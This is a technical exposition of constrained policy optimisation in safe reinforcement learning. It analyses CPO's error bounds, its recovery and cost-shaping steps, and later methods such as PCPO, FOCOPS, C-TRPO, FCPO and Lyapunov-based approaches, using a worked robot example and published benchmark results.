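The surrogate's error depends on how much the new policy changes which states the agent visits and on how much those states matter for cost. In the example, how often the robot reaches the second decision changes by 0.075, and the average advantage there is 75, so the error is 0.075 × 75, or about 5.6. Achiam and colleagues bound these two factors separately.

For the second factor they take the largest value in any state:

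ε_C = max over s of | E[ A_C(s,a) ] |, with a drawn from π′

For the first, they use the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, D_TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|. This is 0.075 at both decisions in the example. They prove that the state distributions differ, summed over all states, by at most

2γ/(1−γ) · E[ D_TV(s) ], with s drawn from ρ_π

Total variation distance is the smallest possible chance that the two policies choose differently when they face the same state. A single different choice can put the robot somewhere else for the rest of the episode, and the factor 1/(1−γ) covers those later steps. Putting the two factors together gives

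J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · E[ D_TV(s) ]

Achiam (2016) had already proved the corresponding bound for reward in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*. The earlier bound of Schulman and colleagues used the largest policy change in any state, whereas Achiam's uses the average change over the states that the old policy visits. The robot can estimate this average from its batch, but not a maximum over states it has never seen. The improvement is only partial, because ε_C is still such a maximum.

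Trust-region methods measure policy changes by KL divergence, so the last step is to relate KL divergence to total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality states that D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. So if the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2), or about 0.07 for δ = 0.01. KL divergence is not symmetric, and TRPO measures it from the old policy to the new one, while CPO measures it from the new policy to the old one. The guarantee holds for both because, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, Pinsker's inequality holds for KL divergence in either direction.

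Using an average is a disadvantage for safety because a policy can change a great deal in a few dangerous states while its average change stays small. In the side-passage example, the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.026 at each decision. The robot faces at most two such decisions in an episode of 1,000 steps, and if it behaves as before in all the others, the average is only about 0.00003. The candidate that breaks the limit is therefore far inside a trust region of 0.01. Schulman and colleagues compared the average with the maximum on a pole-balancing task where they could compute both, and found that the two had similar effects. However, they measured how well the agent learned to earn reward, so their result provides little reassurance about rare dangerous states.

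### The CPO update and its worst case

CPO adds the surrogate for cost to the TRPO update as a second constraint. At each iteration it looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[ A(s,a) ], with s drawn from ρ_πₖ and a from π, subject to L_C(π) ≤ d and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

Since L_C(πₖ₊₁) is at most d, the error bound gives Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)²

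The guarantee is therefore weaker than requiring every policy to be feasible, because each policy may exceed the limit by up to the last term. Achiam and colleagues accurately call this "near-constraint satisfaction" in their abstract. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is more than the proposition shows.

The bound starts from the limit *d*, not from the previous policy's cost, so the permitted excess does not build up from one update to the next. The tenth update may exceed the limit by the stated amount, but not by ten times that amount. The total positive violation, summed over all updates, can still grow in proportion to the number of updates.

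The size of the last term is a more serious problem. For a typical step size of δ = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, √(2δ) is 0.141 and 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, so the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_C. If each step costs 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. With a cost limit of 10, the bound therefore rules out no policy once ε_C exceeds 90/1,400, or about 0.064.

A very small change in behaviour can pass that point. In the earlier example, the robot beside the crate expects 15 further contacts, or 21 if it squeezes past, counted here as discounted totals. If it squeezes past 10% of the time and otherwise goes round, going round must lead to about 14.3 contacts. Raising the probability of squeezing past to 11% gives this state an average cost advantage of 0.01 × (21 − 14.3), or about 0.067. The KL divergence between the two policies in this state is about 0.0005,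 a twentieth of the 0.01 that the trust region allows on average across states. An update that used the full 0.01 in this state could raise the probability to about 14.5%. Then ε_C would be at least 0.3, and the bound would allow an excess of 420 contacts, although no policy can make more than 100 in this problem.

The discount factor affects the bound more than the step size does. Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments with δ = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.995, for which the permitted excess is about 5,600 times ε_C. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO to limits on the probability of a high total cost. They warn that the bound loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region also shrinks. Moving from 0.99 to 0.995 makes 1/(1−γ)² four times larger, and because δ enters through its square root, δ must be 16 times smaller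 to cancel the increase.

The bound allows CPO's policies to exceed the limit by hundreds of contacts because it assumes that every difference in behaviour leads to the highest-cost states, which rarely happens. In the side passage, with an exact surrogate, the true excess was 5.6. Still, the proposition is too weak to keep a robot safe at these settings. If CPO does keep costs near the limit, it must be because the surrogate is usually much more accurate than its worst case, which only experiments can establish.

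### The stricter update

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that does guarantee a feasible policy every time. It charges for any change to the policy in advance by putting the worst-case error inside the constraint:

L_C(π) + β · √(average KL(π, πₖ)) ≤ d, with β = √2 · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)²

The objective has a similar penalty, so the return never falls either. The left-hand side of the constraint is now an upper bound on the true cost, so any policy that satisfies the constraint also keeps the true cost within the limit. Keeping a feasible policy unchanged always satisfies the constraint, so a robot that starts with a feasible policy has at least one feasible choice at every update. As in the results on zero violation, someone has to provide that first policy.

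This guarantee makes learning very slow. ε_C depends on the new policy, which the algorithm has not yet chosen, so a simple implementation would replace it with the largest cost advantage of any single action. Suppose this is 6 and the current policy has a discounted cost of 15 against a limit of 25, which leaves room for ten more contacts. With a discount factor of 0.99, β is about 84,000, so the average KL divergence can be only about 0.000000014. If the robot squeezes past crates 10% of the time, one update can raise that only to 10.005%. Reaching the 14.5% that CPO could reach in one update would take about 900 updates of this size, each with a new batch of driving.

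A less pessimistic β would speed this up, but Achiam acknowledges in the 2016 paper on the reward bound that a heuristic value can let performance get worse. The penalty that Schulman and colleagues' theory recommended for TRPO also led to very small steps, so they replaced it with a trust region. CPO does the same for costs. The later *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which aims to enforce limits in individual states, also replaces its theoretical coefficients with a trust region because they make the steps too small.

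### From the ideal update to the algorithm

Proposition 2 assumes that the CPO update has a solution, that the algorithm knows all costs and advantages exactly, and that it finds the exact solution. The practical algorithm departs from all three, so even the loose bound does not strictly apply to it.

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, and solving the update exactly would take too much computation. CPO replaces it with a simpler problem. Write x for the change in the parameters, g for the gradient of the reward surrogate, b for the gradient of the cost surrogate, c for J_C(πₖ) − d, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence:

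maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Reward and cost are now linear in the parameters, and the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy. With a single cost limit, the problem has the closed-form solution x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ. Here ν has the same role as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, but CPO recomputes it for each update so that the predicted cost meets the limit.

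In the shortcut example, the Lagrangian robot went from 15 contacts per episode to a peak of 55. If each update can still change the count by up to 10 and the predictions are accurate, CPO moves to the limit of 25 in the first update and stays there. If the robot started at 12 contacts, no permitted step could reach the limit, so CPO would take an ordinary TRPO step. If it started at 30, CPO would have to remove at least five contacts and would use any freedom left in the step to earn reward.

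The linear approximation is accurate only for small steps, and solving for x introduces a second approximation. Achiam and colleagues used a policy network with roughly 4,500 parameters for a four-legged robot, so H has about 20 million entries and is impractical to invert at every update. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b iteratively.

CPO finishes with a backtracking line search to catch the resulting errors. It computes the proposed policy's surrogate cost and KL divergence on the batch, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. This corrects for errors from the straight-line approximation and from an inaccurate conjugate gradient solution. It doesn't correct for a misleading batch, because it uses that same batch. It also doesn't account for the change in state distribution, because it checks the surrogate cost rather than the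 true cost. Even an exact line search would accept the side-passage candidate, with its predicted 25 contacts.

### Errors in the estimates

CPO estimates everything in the simplified problem from a finite batch. For example, two out of three batches from the earlier wedging policy contain no example of wedging, the behaviour that CPO most needs to avoid. With such a batch, CPO estimates that it has 25 contacts of spare room when it has five.

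The advantages are also estimates, and the proofs do not account for their errors. Schulman and colleagues state this about TRPO, and Tangri and Calliess state it about both CPO and their own method. However, Achiam's 2016 paper extends its reward bound to estimated advantages by adding a term for the largest estimation error in each state, and the same argument applies to costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, advantage estimates off by up to one contact in every state add about 14 contacts to the worst case. The robot has no access to the size of this error or to ε_C.

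The paper's appendix contains direct evidence that estimation errors affect safety. CPO estimates advantages using learned value functions and a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight it gives to observed costs further in the future. For the more complex robots, setting this parameter to 1 led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. A plausible reason is that when the estimated gradient is too large, a small step back seems to remove more cost than it does. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked almost as well. This is ordinary tuning in a simulator, but on a physical machine, discovering that 1 was the wrong value would have meant running the unsafe policies.

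### The recovery step

Because of these errors, a policy can end up so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet it. The CPO update then has no solution. With one cost limit, the algorithm ignores reward and takes the largest step that reduces cost:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

It then applies the line search as usual. If the robot is making 45 contacts per episode and one update can remove ten, it needs two updates to get back to the limit of 25. Meanwhile it runs one batch at 45 and another at 35. With 20 episodes per batch, that adds up to 600 contacts above the limit, even if both updates work exactly as predicted.

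Proposition 2 does not cover policies produced by a recovery step, because its proof requires the predicted cost to be at or below *d*. The general error bound still applies, but it limits the true cost relative to the cost predicted for the recovery step rather than relative to *d*. In their extension, Tangri and Calliess separate the two cases and bound the size of the violation only for the normal update. The bound on lost reward does not cover recovery steps either, because its proof requires that CPO could keep the current policy, which is not allowed when that policy's cost is above the limit.

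CPO's recovery step lets it start from an unsafe policy, which the zero-violation algorithms cannot do. In that case, however, the guarantee does not cover the start of training.

### Cost shaping as a safety margin

Achiam and colleagues expected these approximations to cause violations, and they added a safety margin. In place of the true cost C, the algorithm limits a larger one:

C⁺(s,a,s′) = C(s,a,s′) + Δ(s,a,s′), with Δ ≥ 0

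*Constrained Policy Optimization* used the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps as Δ. A small neural network, retrained at every iteration, predicts this probability. The prediction covers five steps in the simplest task and 20 in three others.

A robot heading for a crate now incurs cost before it touches it. If the network predicts a contact with certainty from 20 steps ahead, that single contact incurs a total cost of up to 21, while driving through open space still incurs none. Shaping is therefore more selective than lowering the limit, because the margin is largest for policies that spend a lot of time near danger. It also gives the algorithm a signal to learn from before the first contact, which helps when contacts are rare.

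A policy that keeps the expected total of C⁺ within the limit also keeps the true cost within it, even if the network's predictions are poor, because Δ is never negative. But poor predictions make the size of the margin arbitrary, and nothing connects that size to the error bound. The weight on Δ also needs tuning. Achiam and colleagues set it to 1 in three tasks but to 0.01 in a fourth, where the limit was only 0.2. With a weight of 1, a single step with a predicted risk of 20% would have used up that limit.

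### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. The strip has no walls, so only the cost marks its edges. In Gather, the agent earns 10 points for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot called Ant and a simple humanoid with ten motor commands. They tested the humanoid only on Circle.

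| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Full-length episodes per batch | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | About 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | About 3,300 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 200 | 10 |

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline, a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region, line search and other settings. The main difference was therefore that the baseline stored the multiplier while CPO recomputed it. They also ran TRPO without a constraint, and it broke the limits, which confirmed that the highest-reward behaviour in these tasks is unsafe.

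CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five tasks and kept it there, tracking the limit almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks. Those two tasks also had the most episodes per batch, so more accurate cost estimates may partly explain the closer tracking. The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but overshot or overcorrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed close to the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked, the same failure as in the shortcut example. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

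The comparison is fair in its use of the trust region, but the baseline was only lightly tuned, with two learning rates for the multiplier and none of the PID terms that later reduced overshoot. The published curves average over five or ten runs, so low costs in some runs can hide violations in others. A method that tracks the limit closely will probably exceed it in many updates, since its errors can fall on either side of it.

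In every task except Point-Gather, the curves show the shaped cost C⁺, which the algorithm was limiting, rather than the true cost. This is conservative for CPO, because if the average shaped cost is at the limit, the average true cost is at or below it. Plotting the shaped cost makes the baseline's failure harder to judge, because a spike could come partly from predicted risk. A separate comparison plots the true cost for CPO with and without shaping. Without shaping, CPO came close to satisfying the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining error. The good results therefore depend partly on the safety margin from shaping, which is not part of the theorem.

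The last experiment replaced the cost limit with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 was too weak, and the robot incurred very high cost in pursuit of reward. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost so strongly that it never learned to earn reward. Any usable penalty therefore lay between 1 and 5, while CPO reached the intended tradeoff without a search over penalties.

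These results suggest that on simple tasks the surrogate is accurate enough for CPO to stay near its limit, even though the bound permits far larger violations. The results do not carry over to harder tasks. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) reports that on the wider set of tasks in Safety Gym, approximation errors prevented CPO from meeting its limits, and Lagrangian methods met them more reliably.

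## Later on-policy methods and the failures they address

Since 2017, researchers have replaced almost every part of CPO's update. But the four methods below still predict a new policy's cost from the old policy's data, so they are still subject to the surrogate's error. They differ in how they keep a step inside the feasible set and in what they do when a policy leaves it.

### Steps that leave the feasible set

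The CPO update has no solution when no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two so that it always has a solution. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. With the gradients g and b, the excess c and the matrix H from the CPO update, the change in the parameters is

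x = x₁ − max(0, (bᵀx₁ + c) / (bᵀL⁻¹b)) · L⁻¹b, with x₁ = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g

Here x₁ is the reward step and bᵀx₁ + c is the predicted excess after that step. The matrix L defines the distance used to decide what is "nearest". This distance is KL divergence when L = H, and Euclidean distance between parameters when L is the identity matrix.

Suppose the limit is 25 contacts per episode and one trust-region step can change the robot's average by up to 10. If the average starts at 22, PCPO's reward step raises the predicted average to 32, and the projection lowers it by 7. If it starts at 45, the reward step raises the prediction to 55, and the projection lowers it by 30. From 45, PCPO is therefore predicted to return to the limit in one update, while CPO needs two recovery steps.

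This faster return takes the policy outside the trust region. The net change of 20 contacts is twice what the region allows, so the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change, reaches about 4δ. For feasible policies, Yang and colleagues prove the same bound as CPO's. For infeasible ones, they replace δ in that bound with δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b), which is 5δ in this example and makes the error term 2.2 times as large. PCPO thus takes its largest steps from its least safe policies, even though its linear prediction of cost is least accurate for large steps.

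Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle and Gather, each with a point mass and the Ant robot, and on two traffic simulations. They ran each algorithm five times per task, without cost shaping and with a trust region of 0.0001, a hundredth of the size that Achiam and colleagues used. They plot the average cost at every update and, for some tasks, reward against the running total of violations. Averaged over the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times less violation than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. At equal reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather. Projecting by KL divergence gave steadier reward, while projecting by distance between parameters kept the cost within the limit more reliably. PCPO's extra caution did not reduce reward in these tests, but a later comparison, described below, found a large loss.

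### The expense of second-order computation

Both CPO and PCPO need the inverse of the very large matrix H, which they can only approximate. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid H by solving CPO's problem for the action probabilities themselves instead of the network's parameters. If the algorithm could set the probabilities freely in every state, the best update would be

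π*(a|s) = πₖ(a|s) · exp( (A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a)) / λ ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, ν is the weight on cost, and λ controls how far the policy moves. Consider again the robot that squeezes past a crate 10% of the time, with an advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 6. With λ = 1.5, the formula raises this probability to 12.2% if ν is 0.45 and lowers it to 6.7% if ν is 0.6.

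A network usually cannot reproduce π* exactly, so the FOCOPS algorithm uses gradient descent to minimize the average KL divergence between the network's policy and π*. It skips any state in which the policy has already moved further than δ, and it stops when the average change exceeds δ. These steps need only first derivatives.

The ideal policy π* satisfies CPO's bound if the current policy is feasible, but the fitted network only approximates π*. Computing λ and ν exactly also takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues use a search to choose a fixed λ and adjust ν with the plain Lagrangian update, up to a maximum value. This keeps the algorithm simple but brings back the multiplier lag that CPO avoids.

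Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move under a speed limit and two to run in Circle, with ten seeds per task. They compared FOCOPS with CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. FOCOPS earned the highest return in seven of the eight tasks, for example 2,486 against CPO's 1,040 with a two-legged walker. At the end of training, FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit in two tasks, by 0.2% and 3%, while CPO met it in all eight. The paper plots cost during training but does not total the violations. In two tasks the initial policy exceeded the limit, which the theory assumes does not happen, and FOCOPS brought the cost down to the limit only after the multiplier had risen.

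### Oscillation around the limit

CPO's cost constraint has no effect until a proposed step would cross the limit. CPO then chooses a step whose estimated cost is exactly at the limit, so even a small underestimate causes a violation. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf observe in *Embedding Safety into RL* (2025, first posted in 2024) that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot. Their method, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance between policies so that a policy at the limit is infinitely far from any policy below it. Any finite trust region then contains only feasible policies.

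Write mₖ = d − J_C(πₖ) for the room below the limit under the current policy and m = d − J_C(π) for the room under a candidate. C-TRPO replaces the average KL divergence with

D_C = average KL + β · [ φ(mₖ) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(mₖ − m) ]

where φ is a convex function whose slope falls to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero, and β sets the strength of the barrier. The expression in brackets is a Bregman divergence. It measures how far φ at mₖ lies above the straight line that touches φ at m. As the candidate nears the limit, this line becomes ever steeper and the distance grows without bound. The update maximises the same objective as TRPO, subject to D_C ≤ δ.

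With φ(m) = −log m, the barrier equals r − 1 − log r, where r = mₖ/m. The table gives its value for a robot that now averages 15 contacts against a limit of 25. The last column shows the version the algorithm uses, which the next part explains.

| Candidate's contacts per episode | Room left | Logarithmic barrier | Barrier in the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
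| 24.9 | 0.1 | 94 | 9.4 |
| 25 | 0 | infinite | 10 |

Suppose β and δ limit the logarithmic barrier to 0.31 per update. Each update can then use at most half of the room left below the limit of 25 contacts, so the robot's average can rise from 15 to 20, 22.5 and 23.75 but never reaches 25. CPO could reach 25 in one update. The barrier slows the approach to the limit but doesn't change the objective, so the best feasible policy stays the same. Adding a barrier to the reward as a penalty would move the optimum away from the limit.

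### From exact costs to estimates

If the algorithm knew every candidate's true cost, each update from a strictly feasible policy would produce another strictly feasible policy. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the policy changes continuously, it never leaves the feasible set and its return converges to the best feasible return. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every possible policy.

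In practice, C-TRPO has to compute the barrier from the surrogate, so the surrogate's error returns. Write D̄ for the barrier's value at the chosen step. Since the barrier takes up part of δ, the KL divergence can be at most δ − βD̄, and the guarantee becomes

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2(δ − βD̄)) · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)²

This is CPO's bound with a smaller step. If the barrier takes up half of the trust region, the permitted excess falls by 29%, but the bound is still far too loose to protect a robot. The abstract's claim that C-TRPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training therefore holds only for the idealised update.

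The barrier can still help more than this bound suggests, because the surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the step. In the side-passage example, the robot averages 10 contacts, and CPO could accept a policy with a predicted cost of 25 and a true cost of 30.6. If a barrier limits each update to half the remaining gap between the current cost and the limit of 25, the first update has a predicted cost of 17.5 and a true cost of 18.9. The next two bring the true cost to 22.1 and 23.6. The predictions are too low each time, but the robot stays within the limit. The barrier also responds to a dangerous change that barely affects the average KL divergence, because it depends on the predicted total cost and not on how often the robot faces the decision.

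The algorithm's own barrier is weaker near the limit. Milosevic and colleagues chose φ(m) = m log m because it performed best in their experiments, and the practical version also swaps the two policies in the divergence. The result is the logarithmic barrier multiplied by m, the room that the candidate leaves. This product stays finite and equals mₖ at the limit, so the barrier there is 10 for a robot with ten contacts to spare but only 1 for a robot with one. When the barrier is small enough to fit inside the trust region, the remaining safeguard is a rule that treats any predicted cost above the limit as infinitely far away, which is nearly the same restriction that CPO already imposes.

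C-TRPO still differs from CPO in the direction of its steps. It computes each update with H + (β/mₖ)·bbᵀ in place of H, where b is the cost gradient and mₖ is the room left below the cost limit. The added term shortens steps along b, more strongly as mₖ shrinks, so the policy's path turns to run alongside the limit.

### Recovery below the limit

When a policy is infeasible, C-TRPO minimises cost alone, as CPO does, but it continues until the cost is well below the limit. In the experiments, this threshold was 80% of the limit. If the limit is 25 contacts, the robot makes 45, and each recovery step removes ten, CPO returns to earning reward at 25 contacts. C-TRPO takes one more step, to 15, because 25 is above its threshold of 20. Without this margin, C-TRPO could get stuck at the limit, where the barrier allows only very small policy updates.

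To check whether this margin alone explains the results, Milosevic and colleagues added it to CPO and removed it from C-TRPO. The margin reduced violations for both algorithms and slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without the margin still had less total violation than CPO with it, so the barrier also reduces violations. In a separate test, they added random noise to the cost estimates for a simulated ant, and total violation rose with the amount of noise.

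### Violations and returns in the C-TRPO experiments

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks a robot must move forward without going too fast, and in the other four it must navigate without entering unsafe states. They ran each algorithm with five seeds and 10 million steps per task. Unlike most earlier papers, theirs reports the total positive violation over all of training. The table gives this total, with the final return in brackets.

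| Task | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | C-TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, speed limit | 1,324 (3,107) | 251 (1,710) | 2,258 (2,942) | 244 (3,099) |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,142 (2,824) | 81 (1,228) | 3,473 (2,998) | 105 (2,834) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 3,568 (1,696) | 1,423 (1,285) | 3,648 (1,671) | 1,056 (1,669) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 117 (5,570) | 56 (4,632) | 873 (5,420) | 186 (5,513) |
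| Racecar, circle | 2,247 (29.8) | 4,060 (6.9) | 6,032 (24.7) | 1,466 (30.3) |
| Point mass, goal | 2,532 (20.4) | 2,674 (18.8) | 5,918 (17.6) | 2,460 (20.9) |
| Car, button | 6,067 (1.1) | 7,334 (0.1) | 11,359 (1.9) | 6,300 (1.0) |
| Point mass, push | 2,701 (0.7) | 1,825 (1.3) | 2,684 (0.7) | 2,626 (0.9) |

C-TRPO cut CPO's total violation by 70% or more in three of the speed-limit tasks and by 35% in the racecar task, with almost no loss of return. In the last three tasks, which most resemble the robot in a cluttered room, the two algorithms differ by 4% or less, which is no evidence of an improvement with only five seeds. C-TRPO's final costs in these tasks were between 27 and 37, above the benchmark's usual limit of 25. There is therefore good evidence for the barrier when cost depends on speed, but little when it depends on avoiding obstacles.

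With the ant and the half-cheetah, PCPO matches C-TRPO's low violations but achieves only about half the return. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' own results, perhaps because they used a much smaller trust region and different tasks. FOCOPS had more total violation than CPO in seven of the eight tasks, as expected from a lagging multiplier.

P3O, a simpler method that adds to PPO a fixed penalty on predicted cost above the limit, did even better under speed limits. Its total violation was 11 with the ant and 14 with the hopper, at about the same return as C-TRPO. But its return was only 5.7 in the point-mass goal task, compared with 20.9 for C-TRPO, and 0.9 in the racecar task, compared with 30.3. The reward lost to caution therefore depends heavily on the task.

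### Infeasible policies and the exact penalty

PCPO and C-TRPO treat an infeasible policy as a special case that needs a projection or a recovery step. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use one update for all policies. Their method, FCPO, replaces the cost constraint with a penalty on the predicted excess:

maximise predicted return − σ · max(0, L_C(π) − d), subject to average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

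Every policy is allowed in this problem, so it has a solution wherever training starts.

Unlike the fixed penalty on every contact, which failed in the earlier example of the detour and the shortcut, this penalty applies only to contacts above the limit. If the robot takes the shortcut in a share p of episodes, its return is 20 + 18p and its average cost is 15 + 40p contacts. Up to p = 0.25 there is no excess, so taking the shortcut more often raises the return without penalty. Beyond that, the return rises by 18 for every 40 excess contacts, so for any σ above 0.45 the penalty outweighs the gain and the optimum is exactly the best feasible policy. Sun and colleagues prove that this holds in general when σ is at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier. Because any large enough σ works, it is much easier to choose than the size of a fixed penalty on every contact, and final performance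 changed little when they varied σ from 5 to 40.

The main theorem concerns an ideal version of the update that, like CPO's stricter update, includes the worst-case prediction error. If σ is large enough, a feasible policy stays feasible while its return never falls, and an infeasible policy's violation never increases. The guarantee therefore covers an unsafe start, but it does not ensure that the policy becomes feasible within any given time. For the same reason as CPO, the practical algorithm replaces the worst-case error with a trust region. Its cost can exceed the limit by the predicted excess plus CPO's usual error term.

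The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes direct optimisation unstable. FCPO therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which breaks the problem into simpler ones. It adjusts the policy, then a variable that records the predicted gap to the limit, then a multiplier that rises while that variable and the policy's predicted gap differ. The policy step uses PPO's clipped objective. Sun and colleagues compare the resulting weight on cost to a PID controller because it combines accumulated error, current error and predicted change. Unlike the PID Lagrangian method, FCPO can adjust this weight several times on one batch, before the robot runs the new policy.

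Sun and colleagues compared FCPO with CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and the PID Lagrangian method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. Their training curves favour FCPO in most tasks, and CPO rarely broke the limit after its initial exploration. However, the main table reports results from after training, not the cost during it. These results come from testing policies from a single training seed on ten new seeds, with all randomness removed from their actions. In one task, FCPO's return was 96 in this evaluation but only about 47 during training.

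In that evaluation, FCPO had the highest return in all eight tasks and an average cost within the limit in six. Its average costs in the two goal tasks were 30 and 31, compared with 26 and 30 for CPO. These results show no sign that FCPO's caution reduces reward, but they are weak evidence about safety during training because the paper does not total the violations. The table's entries for P3O and CPO in one task are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The table also gives P3O a cost of 286 with the humanoid, whereas Milosevic and colleagues measured a final cost of about 4 for P3O on their own humanoid task. This large a gap suggests that a baseline's implementation and settings can matter more than the differences between the algorithms.

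## Lyapunov functions: turning one total limit into a limit at each state

Trust-region methods predict a new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visits, so they can underestimate the cost of a policy that reaches dangerous states more often. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow and colleagues avoid this prediction by replacing the limit on total cost with a condition at each state that requires looking only one step ahead. Any policy that meets the condition in every state keeps the total cost within the limit, whichever states it visits.

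The idea comes from control engineering, where a Lyapunov function gives each state of a machine a number that behaves like energy. The number is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the machine moves. Engineers can use this to show that the machine never leaves a region around the resting state. For CMDPs, the number is the cost that the agent may still incur. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that this guarantee is weaker because it covers only the expected total cost, not each run.

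### The condition and its proof

Write c(s) for the cost of being in state s, s₀ for the starting state and d for the limit. Suppose that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and that someone has supplied a feasible baseline policy π_B. A Lyapunov function L gives every state a number that is never negative, and zero once the episode has ended, such that

c(s) + E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s) in every state s, with the action chosen by π_B, and L(s₀) ≤ d

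L(s) acts as a budget for the rest of the episode. The inequality requires the budget in each state to cover the cost of that state plus the average budget in the next state. At least one such function exists, because the baseline's expected future cost satisfies the inequality with equality.

Now let a different policy π choose the actions, and suppose it also satisfies the inequality in every state. In the starting state this gives

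c(s₀) + E[ L(s₁) ] ≤ L(s₀)

The same inequality in the next state allows us to replace L(s₁) with c(s₁) + E[L(s₂)], which is no larger. Repeating this step to the end of the episode, where L is zero, leaves only costs on the left:

J_C(π) = E[ c(s₀) + c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … ] ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d

These expectations follow the new policy's own path. The proof therefore has no error term for the change in state distribution, unlike CPO's.

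Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, use the same argument to bound the probability of being in a given state. Stopping the substitution at step t and dropping the costs so far shows that the probability of being in state s at that step is at most d/L(s). If the limit d is 5 and a dangerous state has a budget L(s) of 50, the agent has at most a 10% chance of being there at any given step.

### Sharing out the unused budget

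With the baseline's own future cost as L, no new policy could ever cost more than the baseline. A robot whose baseline makes 15 contacts against a limit of 25 could never use the other ten. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(s), which is never negative:

L(s) = E[ Σₜ ( c(sₜ) + ε(sₜ) ) ], following π_B from state s

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this as the baseline's cost value with an additional cost at each step. Putting it into the condition for a new policy π cancels c(s) and leaves

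E_π[ L(s′) ] − E_πB[ L(s′) ] ≤ ε(s)

In state s, the new policy may thus raise the average budget needed next above the baseline's by at most the auxiliary cost ε(s).

The allowances have to fit within the unused part of the limit. If the baseline visits state s an average of n(s) times per episode, the requirement L(s₀) ≤ d becomes

Σₛ n(s)·ε(s) ≤ d − J_C(π_B)

Chow and colleagues use a linear program to maximize the sum of the allowances under this constraint. They expect larger allowances to permit more policies, and so to be more likely to permit the best one. The solution gives the whole allowance to the state that the baseline visits least, because a large allowance there uses up little of the limit.

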